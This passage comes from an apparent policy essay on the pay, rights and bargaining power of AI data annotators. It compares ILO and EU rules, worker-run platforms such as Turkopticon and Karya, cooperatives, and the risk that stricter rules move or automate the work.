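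The second reform is stricter than Article 15 of the ILO treaty, which lets software suspend a worker first and has a person review the decision later if the worker complains. The difference matters because mistakes are common. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said that an algorithm had cut off their account access at least once. The platforms later cleared nearly half of those workers of wrongdoing, or about one in seven of all the workers surveyed.

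Mercor stopped workers from messaging one another, which the third reform would forbid. A private channel costs a platform very little, and it lets workers compare pay and agree to refuse a bad rate, as GlobalLogic seems to have understood when it imposed its ban.

The directive covers people who do platform work in the European Union, and most data workers live elsewhere. Those inside the Union may have to wait, because until a country passes its own law, a freelancer there generally cannot sue a private company under the directive. The language specialist who called her work for Outlier desperate lives in Spain or Portugal, and both countries missed the deadline. Of the four countries where noyb filed its complaints about Outlier, only Italy met it. Governments that delay risk fines. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ordered Germany to pay €34 million for being late with a directive on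 whistleblowers.

Regulators can punish automated dismissals under existing law. In August 2026, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for firing drivers through automated systems, although the Netherlands had not yet implemented the directive.

Subcontracting may turn out to be the largest gap. Germany had published no draft law by the deadline, though *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) reports that the Bundesrat, the chamber representing the German states, had called for one. The Bundesrat suggested requiring food delivery platforms to employ their riders directly, and Bronowicka and Kocher agree that a ban on subcontracted labour would help. If the same rule applied to data work, a platform could not avoid being an employer by putting another company between itself and its workers, but developers could still buy labels from the platform.

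### Which measures give workers a share in decisions

The table compares how each measure affects pay and bargaining, how far it limits a company's control, and whether workers take part in decisions.

| Measure | Pay and bargaining power | Limits on the company's control | Share in decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum wage in Convention No. 193 | Sets a floor for employees; optional for the self-employed | None | None |
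| Explanation and review in Convention No. 193 | Helps people to recover money or an account | Company has to justify certain decisions | None |
| Presumption of employment in the EU | Brings a minimum wage and paid leave | Few, since employers may give orders | None directly, though employees can elect a works council in some countries |
| Consultation and a private channel in the EU | Makes organising easier | Company must discuss new systems first | A hearing, but no veto |
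| Works council in Germany | Little effect on wage levels | Company needs agreement on monitoring and shifts | Yes, on those subjects |
| Worker-owned vendor | Members keep any profit, but clients can still leave | Members can replace their managers | Yes, on everything except what clients want |

Most of these rules deal with bargaining power or limit control, but they give few workers a share in decisions. Modern republicans would still count the limits as progress, because platforms could no longer suspend people with impunity. Ellerman would say the treaty and the directive do not address the real problem.

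Employee status confirms a company's right to give orders, but in Germany it also lets workers elect a works council that can refuse some of those orders. A data worker there may therefore need clearer employee status before she can get any formal say.

### Data work that workers run

Turkopticon, the site where Mechanical Turk workers review requesters, is the oldest worker-run institution in data work. Two researchers, Lilly Irani and Six Silberman, built it in 2008, and workers now run it as a non-profit. It helped launch the Data Labelers Association.

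The economists Alan Benson, Aaron Sojourner and Akhmed Umyarov tested the value of Turkopticon's ratings in experiments they published in 2020. When they did tasks for requesters with good and bad reputations, those with good reputations paid about 40 per cent more per hour, because their tasks took less time and they rejected less work. They also attracted workers faster, which gives other requesters a reason to improve. This is a large gain from a tool that is free for workers and requires no change in the law. But the ratings only help workers choose among the available requesters, and Amazon still owns Mechanical Turk and makes its rules.

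Researchers at Stanford also tried to replace the owner. In 2015 they and a large group of online volunteers presented Daemo, a marketplace that workers and requesters would govern together through representatives. Requesters first had to give a small trial batch to a few workers, who could point out unclear instructions before the full batch went out. In a later version, requesters' ratings determined which workers saw their next tasks first, so a requester who gave everybody top marks would get careless workers again. Daemo remained a research project and never competed seriously with Mechanical Turk. Its design addresses several complaints about data work, such as imposed categories and arbitrary rejections, but a marketplace also needs paying customers.

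Karya, an Indian non-profit that started in 2021, has found customers. It pays people, many of them in villages, to record speech and text in Indian languages. In 2023 *Time* reported that it paid workers at least $5 an hour, nearly twenty times the Indian minimum wage, and paid them again whenever it resold their data. No other well-known vendor shares resale income, and a similar arrangement would benefit a lawyer whose rubrics a developer can reuse without paying again.

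Karya had by then paid about $800,000 to 30,000 people, or roughly $27 each, which is between five and six hours of work at $5 an hour. It also capped each person's earnings at about $1,500 so that others could have a turn. That much extra money could pay off a debt or buy a computer, but nobody could live on it for long, and Karya did not intend them to. Karya is a good answer to low hourly pay and to the loss of rights in one's work, but managers run the organisation, and the people who make the recordings still lack a say in it.

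Annotators own none of the well-known vendors. The cost of machinery, the main obstacle that defeated many of the Knights' cooperatives, hardly exists in work that people do on a laptop, but annotators' cooperatives face other obstacles. A developer may want several hundred vetted people within days and none the week after, while a cooperative needs time to admit members, and members who hire temporary staff for the rush become employers themselves. Large clients also expect security audits and a sales team.

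A cooperative that overcame these obstacles could raise pay substantially. OpenAI's contracts with Sama set a price of $12.50 an hour. Suppose a vendor on those terms kept a tenth of the price, $1.25, as profit. A cooperative that shared this among the labellers could raise a worker's pay from $2 an hour to $3.25, an increase of more than 60 per cent, at no extra cost to the client. The actual profit on these contracts is unknown and may have been smaller.

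Members would also decide how to share a loss. In a 2006 study of Italian companies, John Pencavel and two colleagues found that pay was about 14 per cent lower on average in worker-owned companies than in conventional ones and varied more, but jobs were steadier. After losing a big client, a worker-owned vendor might cut everybody's hours instead of dismissing a thousand people, though that would not help much if the client had provided nearly all the work. The Italian result suggests that some workers accept lower pay in exchange for security, or perhaps for a vote, which fits the idea that unequal bargaining power and lack of self-management are separate complaints.

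### Will the work move or disappear?

Defenders of free exchange can grant that all these measures help the people who keep their jobs, but they worry about those who lose them. Labels can be sent over the internet, so a vendor that faces a union or a minimum wage in one country can recruit in another. A developer that finds human workers too expensive can use a model instead.

The best evidence on pay rules in online work comes from an experiment by the economist John Horton. On a large freelancing site, he randomly assigned minimum hourly rates to some of the companies that posted jobs. Companies with a minimum paid the people they hired more, but slightly fewer of them hired anyone, and they bought many fewer hours of work. They also chose more productive workers, who may have finished sooner. When the site later imposed a minimum on everyone, the least productive workers lost work. A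 worldwide minimum for annotation could also take work from people with slow connections or little experience, who often have the fewest alternatives.

Companies have also left countries after legal changes. Deliveroo stopped operating in Spain in November 2021, a few months after a law there made delivery riders employees, although it said its market share was too small to justify more investment. Its larger competitors stayed, because meals have to be delivered where the customers are. Data work can be moved elsewhere. In 2025 about 2,000 people in Barcelona lost their jobs at a Telus subsidiary that moderated content for Meta, and Meta said it had moved the work to other locations.

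Google's contractors have had similar experiences. Fortune's *Union accuses Google of retaliating against workers for organizing* (2023) describes 118 people at the vendor Accenture, some of whom improved the answers of Google's search engine and chatbot. In July 2023, while the group was trying to form a union, more than 70 per cent of them learned that they would lose their jobs. In 2024, a unionised team that worked on YouTube Music for the vendor Cognizant lost its contract. Fortune (2024) reported claims that staff in India had replaced the team. Cognizant's spokesperson did not address these claims.

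These cases support the objection less than they seem to. None of these groups had yet won a collective agreement that raised its pay, so higher wages cannot have driven the work away. Google was also cutting costs across the company in 2023. If the union is right, Google and its vendors were punishing people for organising, which even Zwolinski's argument does not justify. But whatever the reason, the effect on the next group of workers is much the same, because they have seen what happened to the last one.

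The fear of losing work also affects governments, even before any company leaves. In December 2024 Kenya's president, William Ruto, said that his government was changing the law so that outsourcing companies would not again face lawsuits like those against Sama. A country that hopes for more data work has a reason to avoid ratifying Convention No. 193, or to use the exclusions it permits, unless its competitors ratify it too.

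The objection that pay rules would encourage automation is weaker. A model's labels already cost far less than a worker's, so a developer that can accept them will use them whether annotators earn $2 an hour or $4, while one that needs better labels will still have to hire people at $4. Higher pay changes the decision only where the model's labels, once corrected, cost about as much as a worker's. TikTok's closure of its Berlin team shows that companies replace organised and fairly well-paid moderators with software, but not that they would have kept cheaper ones for long.

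The risk of relocation also depends on the task. Almost anyone with a screen can mark cyclists in street footage, so a rule in one country may move that work to another. A vendor that needs Swahili moderators can move from Nairobi to Dar es Salaam but not easily to Manila. A developer that wants questions on American civil rights law needs American lawyers. Workers with scarce languages or qualifications therefore run less risk than image labellers of losing work to another country when they press for higher pay.

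Rules that limit employers' control over workers cost less to follow than rules on pay. Giving a written reason for a suspension or two weeks' notice of a project's end adds little to the price of a label, so a vendor is unlikely to move a thousand jobs to avoid it. Some employers may resist a private channel for workers more strongly because it makes higher pay easier to win. In those cases, even a small limit on control could make an employer as likely to move the jobs as a raise would.
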